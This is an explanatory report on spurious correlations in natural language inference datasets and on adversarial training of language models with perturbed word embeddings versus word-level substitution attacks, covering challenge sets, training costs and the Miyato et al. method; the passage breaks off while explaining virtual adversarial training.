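# Adversarial training on word embeddings and spurious correlations in language models

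## What are spurious correlations, and what is adversarial training?

Adversarial training on word embeddings trains language models on deliberately altered input. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector of numbers called its embedding. The method adds a small change to these vectors, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and then adjusts the model so that it still gives the right answer. Researchers borrowed the idea from image recognition. Some use it to improve accuracy, and others to make models more resistant to attack. Some also hope it will stop models from relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in the real world.

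Most of the textbook examples of spurious correlations come from natural language inference (NLI), where a model must classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe two shortcuts. A model might answer "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears, because "not" is so common in the contradictions of the usual training sets. Or it might answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The second shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". But it also gives "entailment" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail that hypothesis.

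### Where the cues come from

The cues come largely from how people made the data. SNLI is a large NLI dataset built on image captions, and its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), covers more genres. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified the workers' habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Workers often wrote a contradiction by negating the premise, an entailment by making it vaguer, such as by changing a dog to an animal, and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause. The SNLI instructions included a sample entailment about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

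Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes the common intuition that spurious correlations are features useful in the training data but unreliable in general. Ordinary training does not mark such features as unreliable. He (2022), in the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, shows this with six film reviews, three positive and three negative, in which only the positive ones end in an exclamation mark. The rule "positive if it ends in an exclamation mark" fits these reviews as well as "positive if it recommends the film". Real datasets contain few counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In the MultiNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples (less than 1%) pair a negation word with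 entailment.

"Spurious" covers two rather different situations, though, and Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate them with two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y_{X\neq x}\neq y \mid X=x,\,R=r,\,Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y_{X=x}=y \mid X\neq x,\,R=r,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

Here $X$ is the feature, such as whether a certain word is present, and $x$ is its value. $R$ is the rest of the text, with wording $r$, and $Y$ is the true label, with value $y$. $Y_{X=x}$ is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to $x$. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that label to $y$. Joshi and colleagues average both probabilities over contexts and define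 a feature's spuriousness as $1-\mathrm{PS}$.

A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, and a good model should ignore it. The word "not" also has low PS, but its PN is high. If "not" is blanked out of "The differential will not grow", a reader can't tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise. A good model should therefore use the word, but not rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the cues studied in language processing, including word overlap, also have low PS and high PN.

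### Challenge sets

To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers build a challenge set, which is test data where the cue leads to wrong answers. The best known is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, but entailment is the right answer for only half of the pairs. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the four models mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%, and BERT scored 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, with about the same accuracy on both halves, so the sentences are not impossibly hard.

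A low score on a challenge set can reflect more than a model's reliance on the cue. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It got 56.2% of the pairs from HANS right and 93.6% of those from MNLI. The HANS pairs also require a model to handle grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"), and a model may fail because of that grammar instead.

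### What the hypothesis alone gives away

An easier test, which needs no new data, is to train a model on the hypotheses without their premises and measure how often it predicts the correct label. The model should do no better than guessing, since the label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on ten datasets and urged that future dataset reports include it.

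Román Jaimes (2025) reports in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Always giving the most common label would score 33.3%. The hypothesis alone helps partly because the word pair "nobody is", by the paper's count, occurs 1,784 times in the training set's hypotheses, always under the label "contradiction".

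So the hypotheses of SNLI carry a great deal of information about the labels. The model that scored 89.4% may not get most of its score from the same cues, because it could also learn from the premises, which the hypothesis-only model never saw. Román Jaimes comes close to concluding that it does in arguing that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given both sentences uses the premise. Their RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from partial input and 91% from both sentences. They then took 300 SNLI examples likely to contain cues, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. The model given both sentences predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six label changes,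 but in only 42% of cases when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the check by replacing the premise with a random one, which should turn almost any answer into "neutral", and counting how often the model's answer changed. Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time. On MNLI, the figures ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. Models do rely on the hypothesis, but the extent varies with the dataset and can't be inferred from the hypothesis-only score.

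Román Jaimes's own follow-up supports the same conclusion. He picked SNLI examples with the strongest cues and had a language model edit each premise so that the label changed but the hypothesis didn't. The full ELECTRA model got both members of a pair right 63.5% of the time. The hypothesis-only model got 0%, because it sees the same sentence both times and must give the same answer. The full model clearly used the premises, though in roughly a third of the pairs it got one member right and the other wrong.

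The hypothesis-only test can also miss cues, so a low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of them. For example, a model that sees only one sentence can't detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong but that become solvable when it also receives the last noun of the premise.

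### Tokens, embeddings and fine-tuning

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries for BERT). Each token has a number, which can be written as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so they contain no information about which words are similar.

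The embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary entry, and in the smaller BERT model each row holds 768 real numbers. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by the matrix selects that token's row, which is its embedding. Training sets the numbers in the matrix along with all the other weights. A text of $n$ tokens thus enters the rest of the network as a table of $n$ rows. Unlike the tokens, the numbers in this table can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

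Most experiments in this field fine-tune a pretrained model. Pretraining trains the model on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset, such as MNLI, with a new output layer for the labels. Three or four passes over the labelled data are usually enough for ordinary test accuracy.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a way that should not alter the right answer, so that the model gets it wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, show a complaint about a container in which bread went stale. Their classifier correctly called it negative. With "bread" replaced by "loaf" it called the review positive. (The altered sentence is clumsy English, a common weakness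 of such swaps.)

Adversarial training builds the search for such changes into training itself. On embeddings, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$X$ is now the table of embeddings for one training text, and $y$ is its correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a table of the same shape, added to $X$ number by number. $\|\delta\|$ is its size under some norm, such as Euclidean length, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for each label. The loss $L$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The inner maximum is the loss under the permitted perturbation that raises it most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over examples drawn from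 the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, in practice over the training set, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11, and the worst perturbation within the radius lowers that probability to 0.6, for a loss of about 0.51. Adversarial training updates the model to reduce the loss of 0.51, whereas ordinary training, which is the same formula with $\varepsilon=0$, reduces the loss of 0.11.

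The label $y$ stays fixed while $\delta$ varies, so the objective assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes the correct answer. The objective has no term for any cue, such as "not" or word overlap. The perturbation is in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so if training on it weakens the model's dependence on a cue, that is a side effect.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

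The word "adversarial" has at least three uses in language processing, and papers mix them. This report is about worst-case perturbations, the $\delta$ in the formula above, which an algorithm computes separately for each model and each example.

Researchers also use "adversarial" to describe test data that people write or generate to make models fail. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) call datasets such as HANS both "challenging" and "adversarial". Wang and colleagues list HANS under "adversarial attacks" next to work on automatic word substitution. But HANS uses fixed templates that target one suspected shortcut, whereas a word-substitution attack searches for any replacement that makes a particular model fail, so a model's success against one is weak evidence about how it will do against the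 other.

The remaining use is erasing information from a model's internal representation. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict some feature from that representation, such as the author's gender or the presence of a negation, and the main model is trained to make it fail. This is also a min-max game, which adds to the confusion, but the input isn't perturbed and the feature has to be specified in advance. A related technique projects the feature out of the representation without using a discriminator. Joshi and colleagues found that this significantly hurts performance when the task needs the feature, as it can with word overlap.

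### Three outcomes to keep apart

Claims that a method makes models "more robust" can refer to any of three results. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Resistance to attacks is how well the model performs when someone searches for changes to the input that cause errors. Researchers often report it as the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model's answer changes. Independence from spurious cues means that the model no longer follows a cue when it points to the wrong answer, and measuring this requires a challenge set or a test like the premise swap.

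Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor measure of how much a model relies on spurious cues. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models for longer than usual and tested each on both ordinary data and a challenge set. Besides NLI, they studied paraphrase detection, using Quora Question Pairs (QQP) as the ordinary data and PAWS as the challenge set. The question pairs in PAWS share their words but often differ in meaning.

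| Model | MNLI (ordinary) | HANS (challenge) | QQP (ordinary) | PAWS (challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

These models score very well on QQP but worse than chance on PAWS. Scores on standard and challenge test sets also change separately during training. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes over the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises to the training data of T5-large, another pretrained model, its MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%, but the rate at which it responded to a swapped premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%.

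A model can also resist attacks while relying on a spurious correlation. For example, a model might answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negation word and "entailment" otherwise. An attack that swaps nouns and verbs for synonyms would never change the model's answer, so the attack's success rate would be zero even though the model depends completely on the negation cue.

Moreover, independence is always relative to a particular cue. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly on their premise-swap test, because a random premise seldom shares many words with the hypothesis, but the same model would fail HANS.

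## Why perturb embeddings rather than characters or words?

Attacks through a language model's ordinary interface have to be typed, so the obvious way to train against them is on text with words or letters swapped. Researchers who perturb embeddings instead give four main reasons: text can't be changed in the small steps that gradient methods need, the number of possible alterations is enormous, an alteration can change the correct answer, and searching for harmful alterations takes too long. Each reason has some merit, but none rules out training on altered text.

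### Text has no small changes

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input grows. Moving the input a small step along the gradient works well for images, because a slightly brighter pixel still makes a valid image, but it works badly for one-hot vectors. If "good" is the third word in a vocabulary of five, its vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and a small step might give (0, 0.01, 0.99, 0, 0), which stands for no word. For this reason, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the embeddings instead in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text model.

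Gradients can still guide changes to real text, though. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack that replaces single characters and uses the gradient to choose them. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ lowers one entry of the one-hot input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

$$L(x_{a\to b})-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

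If the gradient is 0.9 at the entry for $b$ and 0.2 at the entry for $a$, the estimated rise is 0.7. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), the attack needs only one forward pass (computing the model's output) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) to estimate the best flip. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the current text, and a flip is a larger change.

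Whole words are harder to swap. According to the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), HotFlip finds only a few successful examples under strict constraints, too few for large experiments. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, add that gradient-based swaps lose their effectiveness when the model splits words into pieces, since a one-piece word can't replace a three-piece word. The discreteness of text makes gradients less reliable, though not useless, and some attacks do without them. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, built a character-level attack that only queries the model, and it succeeded against both BERT and the much larger Llama 2.

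### There are too many candidates to check

If a sentence has $m$ words and each has $n$ possible substitutes, there are $(n+1)^m$ candidate sentences, because each word can either stay or change in $n$ ways (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*). A ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word has $6^{10}=60{,}466{,}176$ candidates, including the original. Checking them all at a thousand sentences per second would take almost 17 hours.

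The number of possible versions depends heavily on the length of the text. Ivgi and Berant estimated that an average review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, has $2.27\times10^{64}$ versions, since about 97 of its 242 words have substitutes. For SST-2, a dataset of single sentences about films, they estimated about 28, few enough to check them all easily.

In practice, nobody checks every version of a long text. A greedy search replaces one word at a time and keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label. In the ten-word sentence, this takes 50 trials for the first replacement, 45 for the second, and at most 275 in total. Ivgi and Berant use fewer trials by hiding each word in turn to find the most important one, then trying substitutes only for that word. Their first replacement takes 15 trials.

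A greedy search can also miss sentences that the model gets wrong. In an example from Ivgi and Berant, it would choose a first replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 over one that lowers it to 0.65, but only the latter leads to such sentences. Their algorithm therefore keeps the rejected candidates and can go back to them. During training, it stops after running the model 1,000 times on one text.

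The search over embeddings is approximate too. Miyato and colleagues note that finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable for neural networks, so they treat the loss as locally linear. This approximation takes little compute, since for ten tokens with 768 numbers each, one backward pass gives a direction for all 7,680 numbers. It can also perturb the embeddings of words that have no substitutes, which make up about 60% of the words in the IMDB reviews. This could matter for spurious cues, because a synonym list has few useful replacements for a word like "not".

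### The right answer may change

Adversarial training gives a perturbed example its original label, and if the example is real text, a reader can see when that label is wrong. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review. The result, "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study", was still labeled "positive". Changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning, as when "The acting is not bad" becomes "The acting is now bad". In NLI, replacing "child" with "toddler" can change the correct label, because "A boy runs through the park" entails "A child is outside" but not "A toddler is outside".

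Searching for the worst case makes this problem more severe. A model that correctly classifies "unconvincing" as criticism gives the old label, "positive", a low probability, so its loss is high. Because the search selects for high loss, it tends to pick texts whose meaning has changed, and training on them penalises the model for correct predictions.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often attacks choose bad substitutes. PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in the 4,140 news texts they studied. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word as the sentence used it. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

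Other attacks look for substitutes among counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee found that the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. Attacks use filters to remove bad substitutes, but a common filter, which compares the sentences before and after the change, gave antonym swaps about the same similarity scores as synonym swaps.

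Readers notice grammar errors in texts altered by word-based attacks. In the human study *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants saw such errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, while an automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) also warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, and recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning.

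But a change in meaning doesn't always make the label wrong. The news texts in Chiang and Lee's study had only four possible labels, such as "sports" and "business", and a football report with several badly chosen words is still about sports. So their figures probably overstate the number of wrong labels.

Ivgi and Berant tested directly whether word substitutions changed the texts' labels. They allowed a substitution only if it kept the part of speech, made the text no more than 25% less predictable to the language model GPT-2, and passed a check for similarity of meaning. Then 25 graduate students labelled the original and altered texts.

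| Dataset | Original texts | Random substitutions | Substitutions found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 (single sentences) | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

The percentages are how often the students gave the expected label. Strict filtering preserved most labels but left fewer possible alterations. The students did worse on the texts found by search than on the random ones, which would be expected if the search tends to select texts whose label has changed. The samples were small, with 50 to 100 texts per dataset.

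Character changes usually preserve meaning better than word changes, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues. But Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spell-checker can easily detect character changes, so a system can often deal with them before the text reaches the model.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that it is still unclear how to build label-preserving replacements without human evaluation. Perturbing embeddings instead requires the assumption that the label stays the same within the perturbation radius. This is plausible when the radius is small, but nobody can check it by reading the altered example, because the perturbation produces no text.

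### How word-level adversarial training works

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a method called A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make training on altered text affordable. It first trains the model on the original data for one pass. Before each of three further passes, it attacks texts from the training set as follows:

1. It runs the model forward and backward once and ranks the words by importance. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient with respect to its embedding. If the model has split the word into pieces, A2T averages over them.
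2. It replaces the words one at a time, following this ranking, with near neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding space. It computes the lists of neighbours in advance.
3. It rejects a replacement that changes the part of speech, or that makes the new sentence too different from the old one according to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge similarity of meaning.
4. If the model's answer changes, it keeps the altered text with the original label. If the attack fails, it moves on to another text.

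By default, A2T stops when the altered texts amount to 20% of the training set. It then trains on the original and altered texts together, which corresponds to the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its label, and $A(\theta,x,y)$ the altered text that the attack finds for the current model. Yoo and Qi set the weight $\alpha$ to 1. In a test on IMDB, attacking 20% of the data gave a more robust model than attacking more of it.

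A2T uses the gradient on the embeddings to decide which words to replace, but it never trains on a perturbed embedding. Every training example is text that a user could type, though some examples are clumsy.

The quality of the substitutes matters. Yoo and Qi also tried a version in which BERT suggests words that fit the context, whether or not they mean the same thing. This version lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%, while A2T's usual neighbours gave 90.2%. They think BERT's suggestions are more likely to change the meaning of the text entirely.

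### What the search costs

Altinisik and colleagues timed the different kinds of training on the same type of graphics processor. They fine-tuned BERT for four passes over IMDB and over MR, a smaller dataset of short film reviews.

| Training | IMDB (minutes) | MR (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| Embedding perturbations that raise the loss on the correct label | 158.2 | 69.0 |
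| Embedding perturbations that change the model's own prediction | 163.4 | 64.2 |
| Word-level: A2T | 1,600.5 | 448.5 |
| Word-level: A2T with BERT's suggestions | 1,494.3 | 504.7 |
| Word-level: BERT-Attack | 1,495.2 | 461.5 |

On IMDB, training took twice as long with embedding perturbations and about 19 to 20 times as long with word-level adversarial training. (The paper's text gives a slowdown of around 1.5 times for embeddings, which is lower than its own timings.) The search takes most of the extra time in word-level training. Yoo and Qi's attack took 5,988 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about six seconds each. At that rate, attacking a fifth of their 20,000 training reviews would take about 6.7 hours before every pass.

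Six seconds was already an improvement on TextFooler, which took 17,268 seconds for the same number of reviews, partly because it ranks words by deleting each one and running the model again. Ranking words by gradient instead cut the time to 8,760 seconds.

The gap in training time between the two approaches grows with the length of the texts and the thoroughness of the search. Ivgi and Berant generated new altered texts at every training step. On IMDB, this made training 58 times slower with TextFooler and 271 times slower with their own search, while the embedding method of Zhu and colleagues made it 1.8 times slower. On the short sentences of SST-2, the two word-level methods made training 3.9 and 21 times slower, and the embedding method again made it 1.8 times slower.

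Training on real text can also take little compute. When Ivgi and Berant added one randomly altered copy of each IMDB review, without any search, training took 1.5 times as long as usual, which was less than with embedding perturbations. Random substitution doesn't look for the worst case, but a search that does can also be fast. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports adversarial training of translation models on altered text, using an attack that made its three changes in one step instead of searching for them one after another. Training took less than twice as long as usual.

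So the argument about computing time applies to a thorough search, and some papers overstate it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) avoided adversarial training because a search at every step would be "prohibitively slow". *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still says such a search takes too much computation, although Ivgi and Berant had carried one out three years earlier. A run of 27 hours instead of 80 minutes is a serious burden, especially for anyone who has to repeat it with different settings, but it is possible.

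Perturbing embeddings can also require a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues note that a search with $K$ gradient steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes, while ordinary training needs one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls this multi-step search very inefficient for models like BERT.

### A perturbed vector usually matches no word

The disadvantage of perturbing embeddings is that the resulting training examples are no longer texts. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 2.0) and "great" at (1.8, 2.6), a distance of 1. With a radius of 0.1, the perturbation can move "good" a tenth of the way to "great", to (1.08, 2.06), but no word has that embedding. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again.

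For this reason, Miyato and colleagues did not present their method as a defence. An attacker who can only type text presumably can't reach the embedding layer, so training the model to withstand changes there doesn't address what the attacker can do. They offered the method only as regularisation, a constraint during training that helps a model do better on new data, here by making its output change less abruptly as the input changes. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside and studied the effect on accuracy, though they claim in passing that an adversary working on embeddings is strictly stronger than one working on text.

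Robustness to embedding perturbations does not guarantee robustness to real word substitutions, or vice versa. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that a model may fail on perturbed vectors yet withstand every real substitution, because the vectors that mislead it may not correspond to real words. *SemRoDe* (2024) notes that replacing a word causes a large shift in embedding space that differs for each pair of words, and that adversarial training normally uses much smaller perturbations. A model could therefore be stable under those perturbations and still change its answer when "good" becomes "great".

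Some methods perturb embeddings but use synonyms to limit the perturbation. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes two, ASCC and DNE, that keep the perturbed vector within the convex hull of a word's synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. A mixture of 70% "good" and 30% "great" is not a word, but this constraint keeps the search near real words and still lets it follow gradients. Because these methods need a list of synonyms, a bad synonym can leave a training example with the wrong label, as it can in word-level training.

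## How does adversarial training on embeddings work?

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow adapted their method from image recognition, where Goodfellow and two other researchers had shown that a single gradient computation gives a usable worst-case perturbation. They released the text version in May 2016 and published it in 2017 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. They first trained it as a language model, to predict the next word, then added a small output network that uses the state after the last word to give each label a probability. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the system in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. Their version for reviews has 256 numbers in each embedding and 1,024 in the state.

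### One step along the gradient

For each labelled text, a training step goes as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of every word, which gives the table $X$.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in $X$.
3. Rescale the gradient so that its length equals the radius: $r=\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|$.
4. Add $r$ to $X$ and compute the loss again.
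5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

Here $r$ is an estimate of the worst $\delta$ in the min-max objective, and $\|g\|$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient for the whole text, with the gradients for all its words joined into one vector.

Take a text of two words with two numbers per embedding. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, −0.4) for the first word and (0, 1.2) for the second. Then

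$$\|g\|=\sqrt{0.3^2+(-0.4)^2+0^2+1.2^2}=\sqrt{1.69}=1.3$$

With a radius of 0.13, every number in the gradient shrinks to a tenth, so the first word moves by (0.03, −0.04) and the second by (0, 0.12). To estimate the rise in the loss, multiply each shift by its gradient and add up the results:

$$0.3\times0.03+(-0.4)\times(-0.04)+1.2\times0.12=0.169=\varepsilon\|g\|$$

If the loss is close to linear over that distance, no other shift of the same length would raise it more. For example, adding the whole 0.13 to the first number in the first word's embedding would raise the loss by only 0.039.

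A single radius limits the combined perturbation of all the words, and a word moves further when the loss is more sensitive to it. In the example, the second word moves by 0.12 and the first by only 0.05.

If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.5 on the clean text, its loss is 0.693. On the perturbed text, the loss is about 0.862, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42. The update uses the sum of the two losses, 1.555. The min-max objective contains only the worst-case loss, but Miyato and colleagues keep the ordinary loss so that the model also trains on the clean text. Their released code, Google's *research/adversarial_text/graphs.py* (2017), multiplies the adversarial loss by an adjustable coefficient before adding it. Sato and colleagues set this coefficient to 1.

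The weight update treats $r$ as a constant, although $r$ depends on the weights, since a different model would have a different gradient and so a different worst direction. An exact derivative would include this dependence. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, tried to include it in a closely related method for images. They found that the extra term was volatile and could not regularise the model effectively with it. The model did better on new data when they ignored the term.

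Ignoring it also keeps computation low. The backward pass in step 2 gives the gradient for the weights along with the gradient for the embeddings, so a training step needs two forward and two backward passes instead of one of each. This fits the doubling of training time that Altinisik and colleagues measured for BERT on IMDB.

### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

The radius is fixed, but training can change the embeddings, so it can lower the adversarial loss by enlarging them without making the model more robust. If training multiplies all the embeddings by 100 and divides the weights applied to them by 100, the model's predictions stay the same, but the loss becomes 100 times less sensitive to a shift of a given length. In the example above, $\|g\|$ falls from 1.3 to 0.013, and the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.00169 instead of 0.169.

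Miyato and colleagues close the loophole by normalising the embeddings. Each word's vector $v_k$ is replaced in the model by

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\big(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ as a share of all the words in the training text. The calculation runs separately for each position in the vectors. Afterwards every position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the text, with common words counting for more than rare ones.

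Suppose the vocabulary has two equally common words, with the values 3 and 5 in one position of their embeddings. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If the model multiplies both values by 100, the mean becomes 400 and the standard deviation 100. The normalised values are still −1 and 1, so the model gains nothing by making the vectors larger.

Normalisation did not improve accuracy by itself. On IMDB, the model without adversarial training made 7.39% errors with normalised embeddings and 7.33% without.

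### Virtual adversarial training

The one-step method needs the correct label, because $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that label, but most text is unlabeled. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and Maeda's group had developed for images, instead uses the model's own prediction on the clean input. It looks for the perturbation that changes this prediction most, then trains the model so that the same perturbation changes it less.

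The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change. If $p$ is the prediction on the clean text and $q$ the prediction on the perturbed text, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

with one term for each label $y$. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If a perturbation moves the probabilities of two labels from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.42 and 0.58, it is about 0.013.

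Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the search for the worst perturbation can't start from the clean text. With no perturbation, the two predictions are the same, so the divergence between them is at its minimum, 0. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so it doesn't show which direction to search in.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, derive a way around this from the curvature. Close to the clean input,

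$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\top}Hr$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at $r=0$. The worst perturbation of a given length lies along the direction in which the divergence curves most, which is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Computing $H$ itself is out of the question. An average IMDB review of 242 words has 61,952 numbers in its embeddings, so its $H$ would have about 3.8 billion entries.

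The algorithm therefore never builds the matrix:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
2. Move the input a tiny distance $\xi$ along $d$, and compute the gradient of the divergence there. The gradient was zero at the start, so its value at the new point is approximately $\xi Hd$.
3. Rescale this gradient to length $\varepsilon$, and use it as $r$.

Multiplying a vector by $H$ and rescaling it is one step of power iteration, a standard way to find the top eigenvector. The multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of greatest curvature, so the vector turns toward that direction. Suppose the curvature is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying gives (5.4, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.99, 0.15). This one step reduces the angle to the direction of greatest curvature from 53 degrees to about 8. A perturbation along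 the new direction produces 98% of the largest possible divergence, compared with 43% for the random one.

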